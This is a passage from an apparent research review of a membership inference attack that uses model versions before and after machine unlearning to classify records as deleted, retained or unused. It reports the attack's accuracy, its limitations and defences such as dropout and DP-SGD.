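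Their attack sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used. The attacker queries the model before and after deletion and notes the probability each version gives to the correct label. This probability should be high both times for a retained record, drop after deletion for a deleted one, and be lower both times for an unused one. To learn this pattern, the attacker trains a substitute model, deletes some of its training data, and trains a small neural network to classify records from the two probabilities, or from their sum and difference.

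Fu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods, including full retraining. On ResNet-18 image classifiers, the attack put 57% to 96% of records in the right group, compared with 33% for random guessing. On CIFAR-100 with retraining, it got 80% right, compared with 57% for an ordinary membership attack run separately on each version of the model.

To measure the added risk to retained records, they ran the ordinary attack before and after deletion and counted how many retained records it identified as members. They also give the corresponding figure for their three-group attack. The results for retraining were:

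| Photographs | Ordinary attack, before | Ordinary attack, after | Three-group attack, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 72.3% | 86.4% | 94.6% |

(In another table in the paper, the figures for the ordinary attack after deletion are two or three percentage points lower.) The share also rose with the other four unlearning methods. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model fits the remaining data more closely once it no longer has to fit the deleted data. They also found that the model's outputs on retained records moved further from its outputs on the other two groups.

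But these percentages don't include false positives. An attack that labelled more records of every kind as members after deletion would show the same rise, so the table may overstate the added risk. The attack relied heavily on overfitting. When both versions of a CIFAR-10 model were only slightly overfitted, the three-group attack was right just 38% of the time. Accuracy also fell when deleted records made up a smaller share of the test, as they would in practice. None of the models was learning from a data stream, where further training between versions could hide some of these changes.

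*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that access to both versions of the model increases the exposure of retained data. *UNO* (2025), however, found little sign that unlearning increased leakage from image generators. A loss-based attack was right about 53% of the time on both the original and the unlearned models. This is weak evidence of safety, because attacks that use loss alone often miss memorised records.

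Fu and colleagues tested three defences on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The first returned only the predicted label. The second used dropout, which randomly switched off 95% of the neurons in one layer during training. The third trained both versions with DP-SGD.

| Defence | Three-group attack's accuracy | Model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Label only | 53.3% | 68.0% |
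| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% |

They consider dropout the best compromise. It gave similar results on a small Pythia language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, cutting the attack's accuracy from 73.7% to 49.7% and the model's test accuracy from 46.3% to 42.1%. Unlike DP-SGD, dropout provides no guarantee against stronger attacks. The label-only test was also fairly easy to pass, because the attacker simply replaced each missing probability with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.
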